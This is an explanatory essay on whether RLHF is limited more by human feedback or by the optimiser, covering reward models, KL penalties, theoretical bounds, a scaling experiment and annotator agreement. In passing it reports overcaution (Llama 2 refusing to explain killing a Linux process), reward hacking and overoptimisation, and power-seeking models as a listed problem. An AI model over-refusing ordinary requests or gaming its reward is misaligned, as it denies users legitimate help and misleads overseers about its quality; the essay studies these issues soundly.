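# What limits reinforcement learning from human feedback: the feedback or the optimiser

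## How RLHF works and where it can fall short

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it mainly on large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models first learn to predict the next word in a large body of text. This makes them fluent but not reliably helpful, and nobody knows how to write a formula that scores helpfulness. However, people can usually say which of two answers they prefer, and choosing takes less effort than writing a good answer, so RLHF uses those choices as its training signal.

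*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on RLHF, traces the idea to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Economists had long used revealed preference theory, which holds that an observer can infer what people want from what they choose. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) credits a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and co-authors with popularising the version developers use now.

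### One prompt, two answers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether bread stays soft longer in the fridge. The language model being trained is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. The policy produces two answers. Answer A is short and correctly says that bread goes stale sooner in the fridge because starch firms up faster at that temperature. Answer B is a confident paragraph with a list of storage tips, but it gets the central fact wrong.

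An annotator, whom the developer pays to judge answers, reads both and picks one. Each pick is a comparison, and a training set contains a great many of them. In *Preference Data*, another chapter of the textbook, Lambert describes how annotators often mark their preference on a scale with five or eight steps, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". In his eight-step case, the developers reduced each mark to a win or loss before training, so a narrow preference counted the same as an overwhelming one. Comparisons are expensive. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, for data delivered over about six weeks.

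No team can ask a person about every answer the policy will produce during training. The developer therefore trains a reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a single number, to stand in for the annotators. The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

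Here $x$ is the prompt, $r(x,A)$ is the score of answer A to that prompt, and $A \succ B$ means that the annotator prefers A to B. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The log-odds of preferring A to B equal A's score minus B's. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred, a one-point lead about 73%, and a three-point lead about 95%. Because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores, the scale has no natural zero.

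To fit the reward model, the developer adjusts its parameters $\phi$ until it assigns high probability to the choices that annotators made. The quantity to minimise is

$$L(\phi) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r_\phi(x_i, y_i^{-})\big)$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons, $y_i^{+}$ is the answer that the annotator chose in comparison $i$, and $y_i^{-}$ is the one the annotator rejected. Say the reward model currently gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. If the annotator picked A, this comparison adds 0.31 to the sum inside the average. If the annotator liked the look of the storage tips and picked B, it adds 1.31, and training pushes B's score up and A's down. Nothing in the formula depends on which answer is true.

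The last stage trains the policy to earn high scores. From here on the score is a proxy reward, since it stands in for what people want. Training raises this objective:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The symbol $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts $x$ from the training set and answers $y$ that the policy generates. The reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model from just before RLHF. KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. It is measured in nats, and it is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets how much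 each nat subtracts from the objective. Casper and colleagues note that without such a penalty, language models in RL training often drift into nonsense that scores well.

In a toy example, A and B are the only possible answers, and the reference policy gives A 30% of the time. To get the policy that maximises $J$, we multiply each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one.

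| KL coefficient $\beta$ | Share of A if the reward model scores A one point higher | Share of A if it scores B one point higher |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 54% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 5% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Harder optimisation gives the user the correct answer more often if the scores are right, but almost eliminates correct answers if the scores are wrong.

Real policies choose among too many possible answers to list, so developers cannot compute the best policy this way and must approximate it with an algorithm. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) generates fresh answers, compares each one's reward with the reward predicted by a second network, called a value function, and raises or lowers the answer's probability in small, capped steps. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the value function, draws several answers to the same prompt, and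 reinforces those that score above the group's average. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses neither a reward model nor fresh answers. It trains the policy directly on stored comparisons, raising the probability of the chosen answer against that of the rejected one, with both measured relative to the reference policy. Best-of-N draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without training the policy.

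Developers also differ in when they collect comparisons. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses a fixed set of comparisons collected in advance, from online RLHF, in which annotators judge new answers during training.

### Where the failures sit

If the finished chatbot still tells people to refrigerate their bread, several things could have gone wrong. The annotators may have chosen answer B because it sounded confident. They may have chosen well, but the reward model learned to score lists above short paragraphs. Or the scores may have been right, but the policy produced answer A too rarely for training to reinforce it.

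Casper and colleagues sorted the known problems of RLHF into those with the human feedback, those with the reward model and those with the policy, plus a few that arise from training the reward model and policy together. They called a problem tractable if better practice within RLHF could deal with it, and fundamental if a full solution would require another method. Of the ten problems they called fundamental, eight concern the feedback or the reward model. These include the difficulty of judging hard tasks, fluent answers that mislead people, and the use of a single score to represent a diverse society's preferences. The two on the policy side concern models that misbehave in new situations and models that seek power. The researchers classed ordinary difficulty in optimising a policy as tractable.

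That tally points more to the feedback than to the optimiser, but it counts kinds of problem, not how much damage each one does. A tractable problem that nobody has fixed can do more damage than a fundamental one that rarely arises.

Some of the problems also fit more than one category. As training proceeds, the policy moves towards answers unlike those the annotators compared, where the reward model tends to be least accurate. One could blame the comparisons for not covering those answers, or the optimiser for moving the policy towards them.

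*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) examines problems that arise because each stage of RLHF has a different objective. It calls this "objective mismatch", a term borrowed from robotics and control research. Developers train the reward model to agree with annotators' choices, train the policy to raise the reward model's score, and then judge the result on benchmarks or by users' reactions. Engineers commonly assume that a rising reward means an improving model, but the paper argues that nobody has established this link. One of its examples is Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which refused to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer, apparently because the wording resembled a request about violence.

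They thought the link between reward model and policy was the most open to engineering of the three, and the link between policy and final evaluation was the smallest source of mismatch. They also advised holding the other parts fixed when studying one, because otherwise the effects of reward, training and evaluation are hard to separate. The rest of the field has been slow to take this advice.

### Two claims about what holds the method back

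Even in *Reinforcement Learning*, the textbook's long chapter on PPO, GRPO and related algorithms, Lambert writes that "the largest determining factor in its success is the data provided as inputs". He adds that practitioners can tune many of the algorithms to fit a given task, which suggests that the choice between them matters less than the number of new ones being published would imply.

The argument for this position is that an optimiser can extract only what the reward contains, and the reward contains only what the comparisons conveyed. Casper and colleagues give an example in which information is lost before any training starts. One kind of answer is always worth 1 to the evaluator. Another is worth 10, but the evaluator recognises its value only 40% of the time and otherwise rates it at 0. The second kind's ratings average 4, yet it loses 60% of comparisons with the first, so a faithful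 reward model ranks it lower and a flawless optimiser trains the model to avoid it.

Ordinary disagreement among annotators also makes the feedback less reliable. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which annotators agreed with one another, or with the researchers, on 63% to 77% of comparisons. Lambert and Calandra report that reward models typically match at most 60% to 75% of the human choices held back for testing. The two ranges nearly coincide, which fits the view that the labels limit reward models' accuracy, but the figures come from a handful of early projects and neither paper tests this explanation.

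Lambert gives no experiment to support this sentence, and "data" in it includes the prompts as well as the comparisons. A developer who replaces easy prompts with hard ones, without changing any human judgements, might see a large gain that is little evidence about the quality of the feedback.

Casper and colleagues point out that, in principle, the optimiser can produce a poor policy even when the reward model accurately reflects human evaluations. The policy has to find good answers by generating them, and no one knows in advance how much exploration a task needs. Results are often unstable, sensitive to the starting point and hard to reproduce. Training also tends to narrow the range of answers, so a policy may settle on a decent answer and stop generating better ones. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes the KL penalty as a guard against drift that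 also restricts exploration and optimisation.

In the table's left-hand column, where the scores are correct and $\beta = 0.5$, the best available policy gives answer A 76% of the time. If a training run stalls at 45%, the annotators aren't responsible for the missing 31 percentage points, and a thousand more comparisons confirming A's lead would not recover them. On this view, a better update rule, more samples per prompt or a better choice of $\beta$ can improve the policy a great deal with the same reward and no extra human labour. The limit set by the data matters only once the policy gets near it. However, Casper and colleagues don't estimate the size of this shortfall, so their argument shows only that it can occur.

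The claims make opposite predictions. If the data decides most of the outcome, replacing PPO with GRPO should change little and replacing the comparisons should change a lot. If the optimiser decides most of it, the reverse should be true. Each claim could hold in some cases, since the bottleneck may depend on the task and on how well the other stages already work. The argument has continued partly because the two explanations are hard to test separately. Developers rarely know the true reward, so they usually test a reward model by training a policy on it and looking at the answers. A disappointing chatbot can then be the result of either a bad reward model or a badly run optimiser. The people who grade the chatbot also apply the same kind of approval that trained it, so a preference for confident storage tips would go unnoticed in both training and grading.

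### What has changed by 2026

Many developers now get much of their RLHF feedback from an LLM judge, a language model prompted or trained to grade answers, rather than from people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) already listed this practice as an alternative called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Cost and access explain much of its appeal. According to Lambert, new teams often skip human data, and as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. He also says outsiders do not know the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models. Claims about how much human judgement limits those models therefore rest on evidence from older or smaller ones.

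An LLM judge can produce many comparisons, but those comparisons can still be wrong. If the judge is biased towards long answers with lists, it will pick them every time, without the variation between annotators that might have hinted at a problem.

The other change replaces the judge, where possible, with a program that checks the answer. In mathematics and programming, it can often do this by comparing the answer with a known solution or running the code against tests. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, links the success of early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 to such verified rewards. It also notes that their success highlights the problem of reward hacking, in which training raises the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Because checkable rewards largely remove annotator error, the optimiser and the prompts become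 more likely causes when a model still falls short.

Programs can check only some qualities of a reply. A program could confirm that a reply about bread begins with "no", but an annotator or LLM judge still has to decide whether the explanation that follows would make sense to the person who asked.

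## What it means for one stage to be the bottleneck

A stage of RLHF is the bottleneck if fixing it alone would improve the chatbot more than fixing any other stage alone. To apply this definition, a developer needs a way to measure how far the chatbot falls short and how much each stage contributes to the shortfall.

### Dividing the shortfall

Let $V(\pi)$ be the average value of a policy's answers, judged by what the developer actually wants. The total shortfall is $V$ for the best attainable policy minus $V$ for the trained policy. "Attainable" means reachable from the same reference policy under the same limit on KL divergence. So if a small model does worse than a larger one would, that alone doesn't count as a failure of RLHF.

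A shortfall can have four causes. First, the target may be wrong. Even if every annotator judged perfectly, aggregation, the rule that turns their differing judgements into one score, could favour answers the developer did not intend, so the aggregated score $r_{\text{agg}}$ would differ from the intended score $u$. Second, the labels may be wrong, so that even an endless supply of them would lead to some other score, $r_{\text{lab}}$. Third, the reward model $r_\phi$ is fitted to only $M$ comparisons and may not match $r_{\text{lab}}$. Fourth, the optimiser may stop short of the best policy for $r_\phi$ or exceed the KL limit.

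Write $\pi[r]$ for the policy that a perfect optimiser would produce from score $r$ under that limit, and $\hat\pi$ for the policy that training actually produced. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
V(\pi[u]) - V(\hat\pi) ={}& V(\pi[u]) - V(\pi[r_{\text{agg}}]) && \text{(wrong target)}\\
&+ V(\pi[r_{\text{agg}}]) - V(\pi[r_{\text{lab}}]) && \text{(wrong labels)}\\
&+ V(\pi[r_{\text{lab}}]) - V(\pi[r_\phi]) && \text{(misfitted score)}\\
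&+ V(\pi[r_\phi]) - V(\hat\pi) && \text{(optimisation)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The intermediate values cancel, so the identity always holds once the developer has chosen $u$. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, regard that choice as the central difficulty when annotators differ, since the target could be average utility, one subgroup's utility, a personalised utility or some robust compromise. Two developers with the same chatbot but different targets would calculate different shortfalls.

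The bread example shows that one part of the shortfall can be negative. Value here is the percentage of correct answers, and the toy policies use a KL coefficient of 0.5. A perfect optimiser gives the correct answer 76% of the time if the scores are right and 5% if the reward model has learned to prefer lists. Suppose the target and labels are fine, but the reward model prefers lists and training stops early, with the policy at 20%. The total shortfall is 56 percentage points, made up of 71 from the misfitted score and minus 15 from optimisation. Optimisation's part is negative because stopping early kept the policy from following the bad scores as far as it could, so replacing this optimiser with a perfect one would reduce correct answers from 20% to 5%.

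### Why separate repairs do not add up

The four parts sum to the total, but their sizes depend on one another. An optimiser raises the probability of answers with high scores, and a score can be high because the answer is good or because the reward model overrates it. Stronger optimisation therefore produces more overrated answers.

Suppose the true values of possible answers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model adds an independent error to each value, with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation. Best-of-N then keeps the answer with the highest score.

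| Answers drawn (N) | True value of the pick, accurate scores | True value of the pick, noisy scores | Average overestimate of the pick, noisy scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The reward model's errors average zero across all answers, but they make up half of the winner's score. A developer who draws ten answers would gain 0.45 by making the scores accurate, or 1.20 by drawing 1,000 answers instead. Doing both would gain 2.15, which is 0.5 more than the sum of the separate gains. This is because accurate scores add 0.95 with 1,000 answers, so the gain from fixing the reward model depends on how many answers the developer draws. A factorial test, which tries every combination of the two changes, would reveal the extra 0.5.

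Noisy scores only slow the improvement in this example. Overoptimisation, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true value stalls or falls, requires worse scoring errors, such as enormous ones on a few answers.

Economists call this pattern the winner's curse, and decision theorists call it the optimiser's curse. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that it can arise even when a model predicts its training data very accurately. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) surveys published work on learned decision policies and finds that many researchers defend their estimated gains by citing a model's accuracy, stability or calibration, or by evaluating with a model fitted to held-out data. It shows that none of these defences rules out spurious gains, even with data from a randomised trial. The problem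 may be worse for simple models such as linear and logistic regression than for more flexible methods.

Neither paper is about chatbots, but Liu, Shi and Sun make the same argument about RLHF. They compare the utility of the answer that optimisation selects with that of the best available answer, and note that the gap can be large even when the reward model is accurate on average. A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore a poor guide to how much of the gap it causes, even before training moves the policy towards unfamiliar answers.

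### What the recent bounds include

Theorists have been proving upper limits on such gaps, and they divide the gaps in quite different ways. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) splits the gap between the best policy and the trained one into three errors. Concentration error is how far the best achievable result on $n$ training prompts differs from that on all prompts. Optimisation error is how far training stops from the best result on those $n$ prompts. Generalisation error is how far performance on those prompts differs from performance on new ones. With $T$ steps of gradient ascent, the paper's bound shrinks like $T^{-1/4} + n^{-1/2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For stochastic gradient ascent, which estimates each step from a sample of the prompts, the first term becomes $T^{-1/8}$. Halving that term would take 16 times as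 many steps with ordinary gradient ascent and 256 times as many with the stochastic version, although these rates are worst-case guarantees and real training may converge much faster.

The theory assumes that the true reward is available and is a linear function of fixed features of the prompt and answer. Within the theory, this rules out bad labels, a badly fitted reward model and a bad aggregation rule, so any shortfall must come from the prompts or the optimiser.

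Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, drop the assumption of a known reward. Their bound covers the difference between the objective that developers measure, using the reward model and a finite sample, and the true objective for the same policy:

$$\text{gap} \le \text{sampling error} + C(\theta)\sqrt{L_{\text{train}}} + \text{KL clipping error}$$

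Sampling error comes from having limited prompts and answers, and more answers per prompt cannot make up for too few prompts. Clipping error comes from capping the log-ratios used to estimate KL divergence, which developers often do to stop rare, extreme answers from destabilising training. The cap changes the objective, so more data won't remove the error.

In the middle term, $L_{\text{train}}$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the kind of answers it trained on. $C(\theta)$ measures coverage, or how well those answers represent the ones the policy now produces. It equals 1 when the two distributions match and grows as they diverge. $C(\theta)^2$ is the squared ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reward model's training distribution, averaged over that training distribution.

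Suppose that long lists made up 1% of the answers in the reward model's training data and now make up half of the policy's output. Then $C(\theta)^2 = 0.5^2/0.01 + 0.5^2/0.99 \approx 25.3$, and $C(\theta)$ is about 5. Rewards in this theory run from 0 to 1. Suppose also that the lists are all worthless, but the reward model gives each one a score of 1 and judges all other answers perfectly. Its root-mean-square error is 0.1 on its training distribution. Its average error on the policy's answers is 0.5, almost equal to the bound.

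An untrained policy can do well by this measure, however poor its answers are. When the prompts match, its $C(\theta)$ is 1 and its clipping error is zero. Tang and colleagues' bound therefore has no term for incomplete optimisation, which is one of the main terms in Li and colleagues' analysis. The bound also doesn't include a formula for how $L_{\text{train}}$ falls as the number of labels rises, so a developer cannot use it to work out how many comparisons to buy.

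*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) bounds the shortfall using how well the data cover the best policy's answers and the error in estimated reward differences. The proof uses estimates that err on the low side, so the policy is less likely to favour overrated answers. It also assumes that the final policy is exactly optimal for those estimates, so the optimisation part of the shortfall is zero.

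*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), a paper on agents that a person supervises and corrects, gives a bound with separate terms for label quality and optimisation error. A third term covers the difference between the situations in the preference data and those the agent meets. A label goes wrong here, though, because the method reuses a person's action in a predicted future situation, where it may no longer fit. The person's own behaviour is the standard of success, so the person's mistakes would not add to the gap between the agent and the person.

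*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) derives a lower bound on the information a proxy reward must carry for full optimisation to be safe. It assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent and that a capable agent can bring about any given outcome with probability at most $p_{\text{att}}$, averaged over environments. The bound is $1/p_{\text{att}}$ times the KL divergence between two yes-or-no variables. The probability of "yes" is the required safe level of reward for the first variable and roughly the level an agent would reach by optimising an arbitrary objective for the second. If those levels are 0.5 and 0.01, the divergence is 2.3 bits. With $p_{\text{att}}$ at one in a million, the proxy then needs at least 2.3 million bits, while a comparison label carries at most one.

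A proxy that carries very little information can still be useful if the optimisation is gentle enough. A result called "Goldilocks' Law" proves this under a mild condition. For any information limit, however small, there is some proxy within it for which a suitable level of optimisation does better than the best uninformed policy. Whether a reward model is good enough therefore depends on how hard the developer means to optimise against it.

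Each of these five papers takes a single true reward, or a single person's behaviour, as the standard, and none has a term for aggregation. Their conclusions about which stage matters depend partly on which stages they assume to be perfect.

### A limit set by comparisons and KL divergence

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) puts the amount of feedback and the amount of optimisation into one formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) had already measured how the gold reward changes as a policy moves away from its reference. The gold reward is the score from a fixed judge that stands in for what people want. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias study how that relationship depends on the number of comparisons, $M$, and how large a KL budget $K$ a given $M$ can support, where $K$ is the greatest divergence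 allowed.

Their model reduces RLHF to choosing from a list. There is a large universe of answers, each with an independent gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each answer relevant with probability $p$, so $p$ describes how far comparisons made for one prompt help with another. The developer selects $M$ pairs to compare without knowing the rewards or the future prompt. The reference policy chooses among relevant answers without any information about rewards, and so earns $\mu$ on average. The trained policy also uses the labels. Its gain $\Delta$, the average reward above $\mu$, obeys

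$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where log is the natural logarithm. The formula joins two separate limits.

The limit from the KL budget follows from comparing the trained policy with the reference policy. Under the reference policy, the excess reward $R-\mu$ of the chosen answer behaves like a normal draw with mean zero, so for any $t>0$ the average of $e^{t(R-\mu)}$ is at most $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. A standard inequality holds that moving from one distribution to another can raise the average of a quantity $f$ to at most the KL divergence between them plus the log of the original average of $e^f$. Setting $f=t(R-\mu)$ gives $t\Delta \le K + t^2\sigma^2/2$, and dividing by $t$ gives

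$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This is true for every positive $t$, so the tightest limit comes from the $t$ that minimises the right-hand side, $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$. The two terms are then equal and add up to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The number of comparisons limits how much the policy can gain. $M$ pairs contain at most $2M$ different answers, and on average at most $2pM$ of them are relevant to the prompt. Because rewards are independent, the labels give no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than choose the best relevant answer among those compared, or an average answer if all of those are below average. Let $Z$ be the excess reward from this ideal choice, with a minimum of zero.

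The largest of several positive numbers is never more than their sum. So $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(R_i-\mu)}$ over the relevant compared answers, and its average is at most $(1+2pM)e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. By Jensen's inequality, $e$ raised to the average of $tZ$ is no larger than the average of $e^{tZ}$. Taking logs and dividing by $t$ gives

$$\Delta \le \frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

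This is the earlier expression with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$, so the smallest value is $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. The proof holds for any method of fitting the reward model, whether the labels are noisy or perfect.

### A worked example

The lower of two limits caps the gain, one set by the number of comparisons and the other by the KL budget. If $p = 0.01$, 30,000 comparisons give $2pM = 600$ and limit the gain to about $3.58\sigma$, while 300,000 comparisons raise that limit to about $4.17\sigma$. A KL budget of 2 nats limits the gain to $2.00\sigma$, and a budget of 4 nats limits it to $2.83\sigma$, so the KL budget is the bottleneck in all these cases.

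| KL budget | 30,000 comparisons | 300,000 comparisons | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nats | $2.00\sigma$ | $2.00\sigma$ | KL budget |
| 4 nats | $2.83\sigma$ | $2.83\sigma$ | KL budget |
| 10 nats | $3.58\sigma$ | $4.17\sigma$ | Comparisons |

At a budget of 2 or 4 nats, buying ten times as many comparisons would not change the ceiling. The number of comparisons becomes the limit once the budget $K$ exceeds $\log(1+2pM)$, which is 6.4 nats for the smaller dataset and 8.7 for the larger. At 4 nats, this happens only with fewer than about 2,700 comparisons.

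Both limits have diminishing returns, but the returns from data diminish much faster. Doubling $K$ always raises the limit it sets by 41%. Doubling the $3.58\sigma$ limit with comparisons alone would take about 6.5 trillion of them.

These are upper bounds, and a policy may end up well below them. Aouad and colleagues also prove a lower bound, by constructing a case in which the developer compares every pair within a fixed set of answers. They describe the upper and lower bounds as matching to within a factor of $\sqrt2$, but that holds only as the budgets grow without limit. For finite budgets, the lower bound requires $p\sqrt{2M}\ge 4$, which means at least 80,000 comparisons when $p$ is 0.01. Only the larger dataset in the example meets this condition, and the constant in the proof is so small that the guaranteed gain is no more than about $0.13\sigma$.

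The proxy in this construction is the best possible estimate of each reward given the labels, and its average over the policy's choices equals the gold reward. With such a proxy, increasing the budget past the point where the comparisons become the limit neither raises nor lowers the gold reward. Gold reward falls only if the proxy overrates some answers, as fitted reward models generally do.

### The test with a 70B judge

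To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, as the gold judge. They sampled 600 answers from a small Qwen3 model for each of 1,000 prompts from a public dataset of chatbot conversations. The gold judge labelled 300 pairs of answers per prompt. The team then trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.

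They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and applied best-of-N with N up to 8,192, or about 8 nats. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward reached at any N. They also tried exponential tilting, which reweights the same answers by $e^{r/\beta}$, as in the toy bread example. In some runs they made the labels noisy by drawing them from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed about a third of them.

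They then fitted curves to the peak gains, each a constant plus a multiple of some function of $M$. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in peak gain that each curve explains.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Exact | Tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
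| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4B | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

With exact labels, the square root of $\log M$ also reached 0.989 for the 1.7B proxy under both methods and 0.972 for the 4B proxy under best-of-N. The results rule out gains proportional to $M$ or its square root.

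The evidence for the square root of the logarithm over the plain logarithm is weaker. Plain $\log M$ fitted slightly better in both noisy 0.6B runs, and statistical tests could not distinguish the two curves for any 0.6B proxy, though they did favour the square root for the larger proxies with exact labels. The curves are hard to tell apart because both have adjustable slopes and starting points, and $\log M$ runs only from about 6.4 to 12.6, a range where a straight line closely approximates its square root. With either curve, each additional tenfold increase in data brings only a modest gain.

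The fit supports the shape of the curve more than the explanation behind it. In the theory, a policy gains by choosing answers that someone has already compared. In the experiment, every test prompt was new and none of the 8,192 answers was in the proxy's training data, so all of the gain came from generalising to new text. The theory's independent rewards allow generalisation only through the single number $p$. The experiment also increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the curve mixes the effect of more labels with that of more varied prompts. With $N$ set at its best observed value each time, the fits test only the limit from comparisons and not the switch from one limit to the other.

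The assumption of normally distributed rewards looks less worrying. The gold rewards for all four prompts examined were skewed towards low values, one of them strongly, but the overall pattern still held.

The experiment used no human labels and trained no policy. The noisy labels were still unbiased, meaning the better answer was always more likely to win. If annotators consistently preferred confident wrong answers, the ceiling would stay the same, but more comparisons could move the policy further from it.

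The paper names human preferences and policy training as directions for future work. Policy training matters more to the dispute over whether data or the optimiser is the bottleneck, because the KL budget $K$ is a limit that the developer chooses and does not measure how well an algorithm works. PPO and GRPO with a budget of 4 nats face the same ceiling of $2.83\sigma$. A poor algorithm could use all 4 nats on style changes that gain nothing, while a good one comes close to the ceiling. When the KL budget binds, the developer has kept the policy near its starting point, and switching algorithms will not raise the ceiling.

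## Collecting comparisons: noise, bias and what annotators cannot see

Even the noisy labels in the experiment with the 70B judge favoured the better answer on average, but human labels are not guaranteed to. How often they favour the worse answer depends partly on choices the developer makes before anyone compares answers.

### From a prompt to a label

The developer first chooses the annotators. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data company Scale AI to train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following version of GPT-3. A screening test checked whether applicants could spot harmful answers and were sensitive to the preferences of different groups. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an NVIDIA dataset of about 40,000 comparisons, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited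 more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science answers and experience as software engineers to judge code. Companies also collect judgements from ordinary users, who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button without screening or instructions.

Developers also have to choose which answers annotators will compare. Lambert says that they prefer answers from the model they are training or a closely related one, because each model has its own writing style. InstructGPT's comparisons mostly used answers from the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, while Wang and colleagues paired answers from 17 different models. In both cases, the preferred answer only has to be better than the alternative. If both answers wrongly tell the user to refrigerate the bread, the annotator can only favour the one that is better written.

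Labels also depend on the instructions annotators receive. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to prioritise helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness when judging the finished models. The training labels therefore reflected different priorities from the ones the researchers said they really cared about.

Wang and colleagues let annotators search the web but banned LLM tools, and asked them to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words. The annotators came from two companies, Scale AI and Translated. Scale AI's annotators tended to call one answer clearly "better", while the ratings from Translated's clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies train annotators differently, although Translated's prompts may also have been easier.

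InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine contains 36 comparisons, which overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept each prompt's comparisons together in training. A raw count of comparisons can therefore overstate how much feedback a developer has.

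### How often annotators agree

InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A separate group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed on 77.3%.

Suppose that each comparison has a right answer and each annotator finds it with probability $q$, independently of the others. Two annotators then agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, so 72.6% agreement means that each is right about 84% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), from an earlier project, allows a rough test of this model. Individual annotators agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and the majority vote of three annotators did so 77% of the time. If everyone were equally accurate and made independent errors, the second figure would have been 78%, so much of the disagreement behaved like random error. Researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest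 comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion presumably exposed some oversights, though it can also lead people to agree on the same mistake.

Many recent papers report kappa ($\kappa$), which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement would be a kappa of about 0.45 if the two labels were equally common. Newer figures fall on both sides of that, and agreement seems to depend more on what annotators are asked than on the year. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56% of the time, barely more often than chance. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.52 among three raters comparing replies in dementia-care conversations.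 *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) reports 0.71 for a task with explicit criteria on four dimensions, where all three annotators gave the same label to 70 of 100 items.

Wang and colleagues report a much higher figure, 0.89, but they measured it after filtering. Three to five people judged each pair, and the team kept the three judgements that agreed most, then dropped pairs on which those three still differed widely. If five annotators chose between A and B by tossing coins, at least three would match, so keeping the three that agree most would produce perfect agreement from random labels. The effect is weaker on a scale with more steps, but it still raises the score.

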